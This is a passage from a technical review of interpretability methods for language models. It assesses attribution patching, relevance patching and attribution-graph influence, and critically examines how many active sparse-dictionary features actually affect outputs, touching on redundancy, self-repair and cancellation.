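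Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the estimates and the true effects, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship.

| Model | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
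| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP made an enormous difference for the MLPs of the GPT-2 models and little for Gemma-2-2B. On Qwen2-7B, neither method was very accurate.

These results are for the outputs of whole layers, and the advantage mostly disappears for CLT features. Chen and colleagues adapted RelP to CLTs and kept the 100 highest-scoring feature occurrences on each IOI prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B, the KL divergence was 1.15 with RelP and 1.13 with FAP. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.75 with RelP and 0.74 with FAP. Ranking features by activation size did much worse, with a divergence of 1.52 in Llama and 1.25 in Gemma.

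Integrated gradients, an older alternative, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations, so it can capture changes that a single gradient misses. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used ten points, which required ten backward passes, while RelP needs one. RelP still selected better sets of components in most of the paper's comparisons, although not for SAEs on the residual stream.

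### Influence in an attribution graph

The methods described so far give each feature a single score but do not show how its effect reaches the output. Ameisen and colleagues trace that route with an attribution graph. It has a node for each active feature occurrence, each prompt token, each reconstruction error and each likely output token. The weight of the edge between two features is the first feature's activation times the strength of its direct connection to the second. The method holds the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, so the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

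Building the full graph takes about one backward pass per active feature, so it needs far more compute than attribution patching. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and trace back only from the most influential features.

A feature can affect the output directly or through other features. Its total influence combines all the routes, in three steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The resulting table of numbers is the matrix A, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node.
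2. Add up the routes of every length. A covers the direct edges, A² (A multiplied by itself) covers routes of two steps, and so on. The total is B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Read each feature's influence from the row of B that belongs to the output. If there are several likely output tokens, average their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

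Consider a graph with an early feature F1, a later feature F2 and one output. The edge from F1 to F2 has a weight of 2, the one from F1 to the output −1, and the one from F2 to the output 3. F2 has only one input, so that edge becomes 1. The edges into the output become 1/4 = 0.25 for F1 and 3/4 = 0.75 for F2. With rows and columns in the order F1, F2, output, the matrices are

A = [0, 0, 0; 1, 0, 0; 0.25, 0.75, 0]

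B = [0, 0, 0; 1, 0, 0; 1, 0.75, 0]

with semicolons separating the rows. The last row of B gives F1 an influence of 1 and F2 an influence of 0.75. F1's score is the sum of its direct route, 0.25, and its route through F2, 1 × 0.75. By direct edges alone, F1 would look only a third as important as F2.

A drawback of taking absolute values is that opposing routes no longer cancel. Suppose the direct edge from F1 to the output were −3 instead of −1. Removing F1 would then take away −3 directly and +3 through F2, whose only input is F1. The output would stay the same, yet F1 would have an influence of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

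Influence also leaves out effects that come from changing where the model attends. When the 18-layer test model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly through the attention patterns, which are fixed in the graph.

### How well the estimates match interventions

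To test the influence scores, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence that each ablation caused. Of three possible predictors of these effects, influence was the best, followed by the weight of the direct edge to the output and then the size of the activation. They made the comparison on logarithmic scales, so it shows how well each measure separates large effects from small ones, not how well it predicts exact values.

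Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether an earlier feature's influence on a later one predicts how much the later feature changes when the earlier one is removed. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of values, was 0.72. Part of this agreement may be built into the method. They point out that, if attention is frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct connection in the graph, because both depend on the same linear effect.

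Making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model produced effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences then grew from layer to layer. The graph is therefore more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones.

The evidence on attribution patching is more mixed, as the table shows.

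| Source | Components | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | about 2,500 SAE features at each of two layers, GPT-2 small, IOI | activation patching | above 0.999 (Pearson) |
| *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* | 1,000 SAE features, Gemma-2-2B, general text | activation patching | 0.838 (Spearman) |
| *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* | SAE features, Gemma-2-2B | zero ablation | 0.36 (Spearman) |
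| *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* | SAE features, Gemma-2-2B | mean ablation | 0.19 (Spearman) |

The near-perfect result for GPT-2 probably has two causes. First, a single SAE feature is a small part of the residual stream, so patching it makes a small change, and the approximation error shrinks with the square of that change. Second, the Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few features with large effects. The Spearman correlation gives equal weight to the order of the many features with effects close to zero, where small errors can easily swap ranks. In Gemma-2-2B, agreement with activation patching rose above 0.95 among the 5% of features with the highest scores.

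Studies of other components found a similar pattern. In Llama-3.1-70B, attribution patching picked out much the same attention heads as a full patching test, but *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) warns that the two complete rankings are not interchangeable. Agreement can also vary between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which tested two models that control robots, the Spearman correlation between the two methods was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.097 in π0.5.

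Attribution patching estimates the effect of activation patching, which is a different intervention from zero or mean ablation. Its low correlations with those ablations are therefore a separate issue from approximation error. A feature with the same activation on both prompts has no patching effect but may have a large effect when set to zero, so even a perfect estimate of activation patching could disagree with zero ablation.

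The two low correlations are also imprecise. The paper reports a p-value of 0.01 for the correlation of 0.36, which under the usual test implies a sample of only about 50 features. With a sample that small, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. The correlation for mean ablation is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data can't establish that it is lower than the correlation for zero ablation.

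### What this means for counts of important features

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* counts 328 causally important features in an SAE with 16,384. The paper sets its threshold so that the top 2% of features pass, so any SAE of that size would give the same count. With a fixed threshold, the count would depend heavily on the layer, because the score needed to reach the top 2% was 20 times higher at layer 1 than at layer 23.

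Which features count as important depends on the intervention. As a rough guide, if the attribution scores and zero-ablation effects followed a bivariate normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.36, only about 36 of the top 328 features by one measure would also be in the top 328 by the other, compared with about 7 by chance. The real overlap could be larger if the two measures agree more closely on the strongest features, as attribution patching and activation patching do. Still, two studies could each report that 2% of features matter and have identified largely different features.

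A claim about how many features matter therefore needs to specify the intervention, the replacement value, the output measure, the threshold, and whether the features were tested together. Adding up separate scores assumes that effects don't overlap. For the two features that could each change the answer to "Mary", separate removal would suggest that neither matters.

The causal sparsity gap depends less on the accuracy of the scores, because Chen and colleagues used FAP only to choose their 100 occurrences and measured the KL divergence of that set directly. If FAP ranks features poorly, a better ranking would reach the same KL divergence with fewer occurrences, and the gap would be larger than they reported.

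## How large is the gap between active and causally important features?

Chen and colleagues put the gap at about 40 to 1, because it takes about 4,000 feature occurrences drawn at random from the active set to match 100 well-chosen ones. That is close to the largest ratio the experiment could have produced. Compared with a simple ranking by activation size, the ratio is only between 2 and 8. The 100 well-chosen occurrences recover only about a third of Llama-3.2-1B's preference for the right name and about two-fifths of Gemma-2-2B's.

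### The random-selection experiment

On each of 2,000 IOI prompts, Chen and colleagues kept the 100 active occurrences with the largest FAP scores. When restricted to these occurrences, the replacement model had an average KL divergence of 1.13 for Llama and 0.74 for Gemma.

For comparison, occurrences were drawn at random from the same active set, in increasingly large draws, until the KL divergence fell to the same level. This took roughly 4,000 occurrences in both models, which gives the ratio of about 40.

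Chen and colleagues conclude that "the vast majority of active features are causally irrelevant" and that researchers should therefore prune features before explaining them. Random selection is a fair baseline for judging whether pruning helps, because existing pipelines often explain features sampled uniformly, but comparing against it gives weaker evidence about how many features matter.

### Why the ratio is close to its ceiling

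A random draw can't be larger than the active set. Llama averages 4,188 active occurrences per prompt, so the ratio could not have exceeded 4,188 / 100, or about 42. Gemma averages 5,190, so its limit was about 52. A draw of 4,000 keeps 96% of Llama's average active set and 77% of Gemma's. If a prompt has fewer than 4,000 active occurrences, the draw keeps them all.

Random sampling explains much of this. Suppose that exactly 100 of the 4,188 occurrences matter and the rest do nothing. A random draw of 2,000 occurrences would include, on average, about 48 of the 100 that matter (100 × 2,000 / 4,188).

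| Size of random draw | Share of the active set | Average number of the 100 included |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 24 |
| 2,000 | 48% | 48 |
| 3,000 | 72% | 72 |
| 4,000 | 96% | 96 |

A random draw has to keep 90% of the active set to include 90 of the 100 on average. This percentage doesn't depend on the size of the active set, but the ratio does: it would be 9 for a set of 1,000 and 900 for a set of 100,000.

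The ratio therefore grows with the length of the prompt. An irrelevant paragraph at the start of an IOI prompt would add thousands of active occurrences, but the model would probably need much the same features to choose the name. At 280 active occurrences per token, a 1,000-token prompt would have a ceiling of 2,800 to 1. The ratio falls as the budget of chosen occurrences grows. With a budget of 800 instead of 100, the ceiling for Llama would be about 5 to 1.

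In real models the other features do have some effect. If the effects of separate features simply added up, the ratio would be

ratio = (active occurrences / chosen occurrences) × share of the total effect that the chosen set carries

because a random draw would carry, on average, the same share of the total effect as its share of the active set. The 100 chosen occurrences have a faithfulness of 0.34 in Llama. A random 34% of the active set, or about 1,420 occurrences, should then do as well, which gives a ratio of 14. In Gemma the faithfulness is 0.39, so about 2,020 occurrences should be enough, for a ratio of 20.

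The measured figure of about 4,000 is two to three times the estimate, which suggests that the effects don't just add up. One likely reason is that features work in chains. If an effect depends on three features in a row, a random half of the active set contains all three only about one time in eight. The estimate also uses faithfulness, while the experiment matched KL divergence. A ratio of 40 probably reflects both how many features do little and how badly random deletion disrupts the model.

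### Comparison with ranking by activation size

A researcher who couldn't compute FAP scores could instead keep the strongest activations, since activation sizes are available as soon as the model has run. Chen and colleagues tested ranking by activation size at several budgets on both tasks. The table compares their KL divergences for this ranking with the result for 100 occurrences chosen by FAP.

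| Task and model | FAP, 100 kept | Activation size, 200 kept | Activation size, 400 kept | Activation size, 800 kept | Budget needed to match FAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Llama | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.87 | 2 to 4 times |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.74 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 4 to 8 times |
| Doc-String, Llama | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 4 to 8 times |
| Doc-String, Gemma | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 | about 8 times |

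The ratios in the last column were calculated from the published tables; Chen and colleagues do not report them. Linear interpolation between neighboring budgets gives matching points of about 360, 740, 760 and 800 occurrences.

By this comparison, the gap on IOI is about 4 to 1 in Llama and 7 to 1 in Gemma, rather than 40 to 1. Activation size is a poor guide to importance compared with FAP, but much better than chance. In Llama, the 360 occurrences with the largest activations do about as well as 4,000 chosen at random.

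The ratio for Gemma on Doc-String is the least certain because the eightfold difference in budget corresponds to a very small difference in output. With activation ranking, the KL divergence falls only from 0.43 with 50 occurrences to 0.36 with 800. A change of 0.01 in either figure, which rounding alone could nearly produce, would move the matching point by about 100 occurrences.

### What 100 occurrences reproduce

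Both comparisons use the fidelity of the 100 chosen occurrences as their target, which is far from a perfect match. A perfect match would have a KL divergence of 0 and a faithfulness of 1.

| IOI, 100 occurrences chosen by FAP | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of average active set | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| KL divergence (standard deviation) | 1.13 (0.53) | 0.74 (0.37) |
| Faithfulness (standard deviation) | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.39 (0.43) |

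If the original model were certain of the next token, a KL divergence of 1.13 would mean that the pruned model gave that token a probability of *e* to the power of −1.13, or 32%. A divergence of 0.74 would mean 48%.

The kept set also falls well short of the full model in faithfulness. In the earlier example, where the logit difference is 4 for the full model and −1 for the baseline, a faithfulness of 0.34 gives the kept set a logit difference of −1 + 0.34 × 5 = 0.7. The kept set therefore makes the right name twice as likely as the wrong one, while the full model makes it 55 times as likely. In Gemma, the results varied so much from prompt to prompt that the average is a poor estimate for any single prompt.

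Pruning with ordinary FAP at 100 occurrences changed the model's prediction on 44.6% of the 500 separate IOI prompts that Chen and colleagues used to tune a variant of FAP. The average KL divergence on those prompts was 1.14, almost the same as Llama's in the main experiment.

Features outside the top 100 therefore matter a good deal. Raising the budget to 800 lowers Llama's KL divergence to 0.22 and raises its faithfulness to 0.76. For Gemma, the figures are 0.15 and 0.90. About a fifth of Llama's active occurrences recover about three-quarters of its logit difference, and less than a sixth of Gemma's recover nine-tenths. Most active features seem to matter little on these prompts, but the number that matter is closer to several hundred than to 100.

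The results also depend on how fidelity is measured. With 100 occurrences in Llama, relevance patching nearly matched FAP on KL divergence, but its faithfulness was only 0.22.

### How many features have an effect on their own

Patching features one at a time gives a count that doesn't depend on a random baseline. When Chen and colleagues did this, an average of about 255 features per prompt in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any effect, or 6% and 4% of the average active set.

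The paper's own pruning results suggest that these counts are not the numbers of features that matter. A ranking by patching effect puts every feature with an effect first and orders the rest more or less at random, so a budget of 400 should keep nearly all of Llama's 255 effective features, plus about 145 arbitrary ones. The resulting KL divergence is 1.19, compared with 0.53 for FAP at the same budget.

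The 400 occurrences that FAP keeps must also include at least 145, on average, that have no effect when patched alone. Since FAP does so much better, some of those occurrences must matter when kept together with others. The result is the same for Gemma on a smaller scale. With a budget of 200, slightly more than its 185 effective features, the divergence is 0.76 for the patching ranking and 0.52 for FAP.

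The tables also show that adding features almost at random helps little. Going from 400 to 800 occurrences under the patching ranking, where the added features are close to a random selection, lowers Llama's KL divergence by 0.06. The next 400 occurrences in FAP's ranking lower it by 0.31. Since both steps add the same number of occurrences, this suggests that features well below the top 100 still differ in importance.

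Some of the zeros may also be rounding errors, because limited-precision arithmetic can round a very small effect to zero.

### What happens when important features are removed

Chen and colleagues measured how well a model works with only a few features left. Other studies remove a few features and keep the rest. If researchers also remove the same number of other features for comparison, the result doesn't depend on the size of the active set, so it avoids the main weakness of the ratio of 40.

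*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. On one task, the test used only examples that the intact model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Zeroing 9 selected SAE features at the last position of the prompt cut accuracy to 18.4%. When random sets of 9 features that were active about as often and as strongly were zeroed instead, accuracy averaged 93.6%.

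Matching for activation rules out strong activation as the only reason the 9 features mattered. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the type of SAE.

Shu and colleagues found a similar contrast with GradSAE, which uses the same kind of gradient estimate as attribution patching, with zero as the new activation. GradSAE averages the scores over all tokens of the prompt and keeps only features that support the answer. They tested it on reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly. They zeroed the highest-scoring features at every token and counted how many answers still matched exactly, then did the same for the features with the highest average activation.

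| Features zeroed | Exact answers left, strongest activations removed | Exact answers left, highest GradSAE scores removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| about 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Ten features chosen by GradSAE did slightly more damage than about 51 chosen by activation, a ratio of roughly 5 to 1. Chen and colleagues' tables show a ratio in the same range for their comparison with activation ranking, although the model, task and kind of dictionary differ.

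The results so far are for an SAE at layer 9. At layers 20 and 31, removing about half as many features as are active at one token left 9.1% and 6.5% of answers intact when GradSAE's ranking determined which features to remove, compared with 73.8% and 69.5% when the activation ranking did. The difference was smaller in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where 48.6% of answers stayed intact under GradSAE's ranking and 65.7% under the activation ranking.

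The lowest-ranked features had little effect on the model's answers. Removing the 51 features with the lowest GradSAE scores left 98.2% of answers unchanged, and removing the 51 with the lowest activations left 98.4% unchanged. The two sets shared only 0.33% of their features, so nearly all of these roughly 100 features can be removed with little effect, at least when each set is removed separately. Shu and colleagues infer from this that the vast majority of features have no influence on the output.

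The experiment doesn't quite establish that. The 51 features are about half of the 103 active at one token, but the scores are averages over the whole prompt, and many more features must be active somewhere in it. The top and bottom sets are therefore the two extremes of a long list, and the test reveals little about the features in between. The 18% overlap between the two top sets supports this reading, because chance alone would have given about 50% if both methods had split the same 103 features in half.

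Shu and colleagues also compared different questions about the same passage. About 90% of the most strongly active features stayed the same from one question to another, but only about 50% of the features with the highest GradSAE scores did. Most active features reflect the shared passage, while those that matter to the answer depend much more on the question.

Removing selected features sometimes does no more damage than removing random ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested sets of neurons on six tasks and compared each set with a random set of the same size. The selected neurons mattered on most tasks, but removing the IOI set did not change accuracy on IOI. When the study repeated its tests on Gemma-2-2B with SAE features, removing the selected features did about as much damage on every task as removing the selected neurons.

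This result shows that a small set of features that matters on one prompt doesn't necessarily matter for the task as a whole. The neuron sets contained only neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of a task's prompts. The names in IOI change from prompt to prompt, so a common set may leave out the neurons that carry the answer. Chen and colleagues chose a new set for every prompt, so this result doesn't contradict theirs.

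### Circuit sizes in earlier studies

Researchers had found small sets of influential features before Chen and colleagues named the gap. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on IOI with Pythia-410M, a small research model. They ran the model on two versions of a sentence with different names, then copied SAE features at one layer from the second run into the first, starting with the most effective. After each step, they measured the KL divergence between the altered run's output and the model's original output on the second sentence.

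A relatively small number of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features changed the output more than the same number of principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. The comparison shows that the effect on the output was concentrated in few SAE features, and that it was not concentrated in this way for a dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty. It doesn't give a ratio of active to important features, because it compares two ways of dividing up the activations.

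Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) quantified the gap in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They studied how models choose between singular and plural verbs, for example after "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". They looked for a circuit, a set of connected features that accounts for the behavior. Each node in the circuit was either an SAE feature or the reconstruction error of one SAE. To measure faithfulness, they set everything outside the circuit to its average value.

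| Model | Nodes for most of the performance | Neurons for half of the performance | Circuit studied in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 | 86 nodes, faithfulness 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 | 223 nodes, faithfulness 0.21 |

The circuits in the last column are for sentences with a relative clause, like the one about the athlete, whereas the other figures are averages over four types of sentence. Marks and colleagues deliberately kept the detailed circuits small so that they could label every feature by hand. As with the 100 occurrences in IOI, the set that people could inspect accounted for only a minor part of the behavior. (The neuron counts are now out of date: *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* needed only about 200 neurons for nearly full faithfulness on the same benchmark, though in a different model.)

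Two choices in the method make these circuits look smaller than they are. Marks and colleagues left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words. They also let the circuits include error nodes, each of which contains everything that one SAE fails to capture at one position. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that a worse SAE makes the circuit seem to need fewer features, because more of the information is left in the error node.

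That study avoided error nodes. It placed four SAEs about ten layers apart in the residual stream and trained a mask to select the features to keep, instead of scoring each feature separately. One of its circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. The IOI circuit needed many more because the residual stream has to carry each name through the whole model, which requires a feature for that name in every SAE.

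Differences in scope and method help explain how fewer than 20 features could give 95% faithfulness when 100 occurrences gave 34%. The smaller circuit covers only four points in the model, and its features were selected directly for their effect on the logit difference. The study also used mean ablation over the task's own prompts, as Marks and colleagues did, so the circuit needs no features to represent what the prompts have in common.

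## Why do most active features change the output so little?

An active feature can leave the output almost unchanged for several reasons. It may help with a different prediction, or it may be just as active on the comparison prompt. Another feature may duplicate or offset its effect. Finally, the rest of the model may not use what the feature represents. Only this last reason would make the feature unused in general, and not just for the output that researchers measured. Nobody knows how much each reason contributes to the causal sparsity gap.

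### Features for other predictions

Chen and colleagues measured KL divergence only at the last token of each prompt. A transformer predicts a next token at every position, so on a 15-token prompt they checked one prediction out of 15. A feature that is active on "long" in "Arthur and Ruby had a long argument" may help predict "argument" and contribute nothing to predicting the name at the end.

Some active features can't affect the final prediction. Only attention carries information between positions, and a last-layer CLT feature writes to the residual stream after the last attention step, so it can affect the final prediction only if it is active at the final token. If every layer had the same number of active features, this would rule out 1/16 × 14/15, or about 6%, of Llama's active occurrences. The true share is probably lower, because the number of active features tends to drop in the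 last few layers.

The measures can also miss effects on other possible next tokens, because logit difference ignores most of them and KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely ones. If removing a feature halves a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.005%, the token's logit falls by about 0.69 relative to the others, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00002.

Cho and colleagues used a more favorable measure, the effect of a single-token feature on the logit of its own token. They selected such features from the 3.9 million in three families of public SAEs, which cover six models, and removed each one wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text. In 178 of the 208 layers, this lowered the logit significantly more than removing random features with similar average activations did.

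Most of these effects were still small, as the results by type of word show.

| Type of word | Average change in logit | Features that changed it by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | −0.033 | 9% |

One likely reason is that an early-layer feature for a noun is mostly active at the noun itself, where the same noun is unlikely to come next. Information about the noun may be more useful at later positions, which the test didn't cover.

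The effect on the logit grew with depth. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope SAEs, removing a feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Early removals caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption to later layers as late ones did. Much of that difference may be due to the number of layers left to disrupt, since a layer in the first quarter of a 26-layer model has about seven times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter.

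Different tasks also depend on different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested four in-context tasks on Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE at layer 12. For each task, it selected the SAE features that were active at the final token on at least 90% of prompts, then zeroed them all together.

Each cell in the table gives the number of features removed, the accuracy afterwards and, in brackets, the average accuracy for 20 control sets matched for activation.

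| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier pattern | 5: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Give the label for a set of trigger words | 25: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Apply a rule about invented words | 78: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translate a word | 27: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16: 66.0% (97.5%) |

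Removing the selected features did more damage than removing the controls in all 12 cases. The study chose the features by how consistently they were active, without using a causal score, so consistent activity across a task may be a better sign of importance than strong activity on one prompt. The study removed each set as a whole, so the results don't show that every feature in it matters.

The sets selected for any two tasks shared at most 40% of their combined features. None of the selected features was among the thousands that a separate test had linked to knowing which country a city is in. A feature can therefore be important for copying a word and play no identified part in recalling a country. However, the copying features may be inactive on questions about cities, so this doesn't show that they are active there without affecting the output.

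### Features that stay the same on both prompts

Contrastive scores such as FAP give zero to any feature that is equally active on the clean and the corrupted prompt, even if the model couldn't answer without it. For example, in "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", two tokens come before the first name. If the corrupted prompt changes only the names, every feature at those two tokens has the same activation on both prompts. At about 280 active features per token in Llama, roughly 560 feature occurrences would score exactly zero.

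Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different kinds of ablation on a single scale. They developed it for neurons and similar units, but the arithmetic also works for features. If *v* is the value that replaces the activation, the dose is

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

where *m* is the midpoint between the activations on the two prompts, and Δ is the activation on the other prompt minus the activation on the original. The dose is 1 if nothing changes, 0 at the midpoint and −1 if the activation takes its value from the other prompt.

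Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the other, so *m* = 2 and Δ = −2. Setting it to zero is a dose of 2 × 2 / −2 = −2, which goes beyond a full swap. If the activations are 30 and 29 instead, the dose is −59, and zero ablation mostly removes activation that both prompts share and that a swap would leave in place. If the activations are equal, Δ is zero and the scale doesn't apply.

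A contrastive score of zero therefore shows only that the feature doesn't help to tell the two prompts apart.

### Features with substitutes

Two features may carry the same information, so that either is enough without the other. Suppose a later part of the model checks whether the name Jacob has appeared. Feature A or feature B can trigger the check, and a second trigger adds nothing:

logit difference = 4 × min(1, activation of A + activation of B)

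Both activations are 1 on the prompt.

| Features present | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| A and B | 4 |
| A only | 4 |
| B only | 4 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing either feature alone has no effect, but removing both eliminates the whole preference. Gradient-based estimates also miss this effect, because a small change to either activation leaves the sum above 1, where the gradient is zero. A researcher who discarded every feature with a score of zero would discard both.

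Chen and colleagues found a likely real case in Llama-3.2-1B. Feature 2703 in layer 0 (L0.2703) responds to tokens that start with "J", such as "Java" and "Jacob", while L0.5905 responds specifically to "Jacob". Their synergy, the recovery from both features together minus the sum of their separate recoveries, was about −0.375. In the invented example, it would be 4 − 4 − 4 = −4. A negative synergy means that the features overlap, but it doesn't show how completely. The synergy would be −0.375 if two features recovered 0.375 each alone and 0.375 together, or if they recovered 0.5 each alone and 0.625 together.

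Chen and colleagues suggest that L0.5905 may be a backup for L0.2703 that the CLT learned by overfitting, or that the activity of L0.5905 may create a shortcut that suppresses the contribution of L0.2703 when the name is Jacob. If the CLT did create the backup, the original model may not contain this redundancy.

L0.2703 also shows why a feature with a substitute may still be worth keeping. It had a positive synergy of about 0.156 with L5.8201, a feature for given names. Chen and colleagues think that the early signal "starts with J" strengthens the later signal "is a name".

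Some components seem to act as substitutes only after another component fails. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair across the kind of text that models train on, even when only a single attention head was removed. The repair was imperfect and noisy, and its extent varied from head to head.

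In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the backup heads that Wang and colleagues had seen take over in the IOI task. Removing the three main heads changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that tests of single components in the intact model can fail to tell a backup from an irrelevant component. If the backup does nothing until the main component fails, the two can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. The remedy is to measure each candidate twice:

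growth = effect of removing it after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues first removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore seem to respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

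These self-repair results are for attention heads and layers. For SAE features, Cho and colleagues found a recovery in token rank with LlamaScope, which may be a sign of redundancy. They measured the rank at the layer where they removed the feature, before later layers could respond. The recovery may therefore mean that other features in the residual stream still held the same information, or just that the removed feature contributed little.

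Chen and colleagues attribute the many zero effects in their single-feature tests to redundancy and compensation, but a result from Shu and colleagues suggests that redundancy isn't the whole explanation. When they removed the 51 lowest-ranked features together, 98.2% of answers stayed the same. If those features had mainly been substitutes for each other, removing them together should have changed more answers.

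The random-selection experiment supports the same conclusion. If a feature has one substitute, a random half of the active features includes the feature or its substitute about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a feature without a substitute. Widespread redundancy should therefore make a model more tolerant of random deletion. In Llama, however, the random selection had to be nearly three times as large as predicted by adding up the features' separate effects. Any benefit from substitutes was evidently smaller than the harm from deleting features that work only together.

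### Effects that cancel out

Redundant features have small effects when removed separately and a large effect when removed together. Opposing features show the reverse pattern. If one raises the logit difference by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing either has a large effect, but removing both has none. Opposing features can therefore explain why removing a large group changes little, but not why so many features have no effect when patched alone. Cancellation can leave a single feature with no effect only if that feature influences the output by several routes that offset each other.

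In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) came across cancellation while studying how Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judges whether statements are true. They told the model to answer incorrectly and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a statement's truth from a single direction in the residual stream. They then looked for the SAE features responsible for that direction's effect on the answer. Their main set contained 16 features that ranked high on both alignment with the probe and the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False".

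| Removed at layer 20 | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features ranked high on both measures | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The 16 features ranked high on both measures changed two-thirds as many answers as the whole direction did, though not necessarily the same ones. The dictionary has 16,384 features, but only some are active on any one prompt, so comparing 16 with 16,384 exaggerates the contrast between active and important features.

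At first, removing more of the features that ranked high on both measures changed more answers. Removing 96 features changed 31% of answers, but when Tiwari and colleagues removed 30 more, the share fell to 10%. Removing all 126 changed fewer answers than removing a set of 16. The last 30 had pushed the answer in the opposite direction from the others, so removing them largely undid the earlier change. The model still answered "True" or "False" confidently, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

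Some model components also routinely counteract others. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* traced this kind of suppression to a small number of neurons.

Ahmad and colleagues think that such opposition explains what looks like self-repair. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They changed this main signal by different doses and measured how much a later component supported the right answer:

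contribution of later component = own part + γ × λ

Here λ is the dose applied to the main neurons, and γ is a fixed number for each later component. If γ is negative, the component opposes the main signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

Suppose a counterweight's own part is 1 and its γ is −3. In the intact model, λ is 1 and the contribution is 1 − 3 = −2, so the component opposes the answer. With the main signal at its midpoint, λ is 0 and the contribution is +1. A researcher who compared only these two measurements might conclude that a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule both times.

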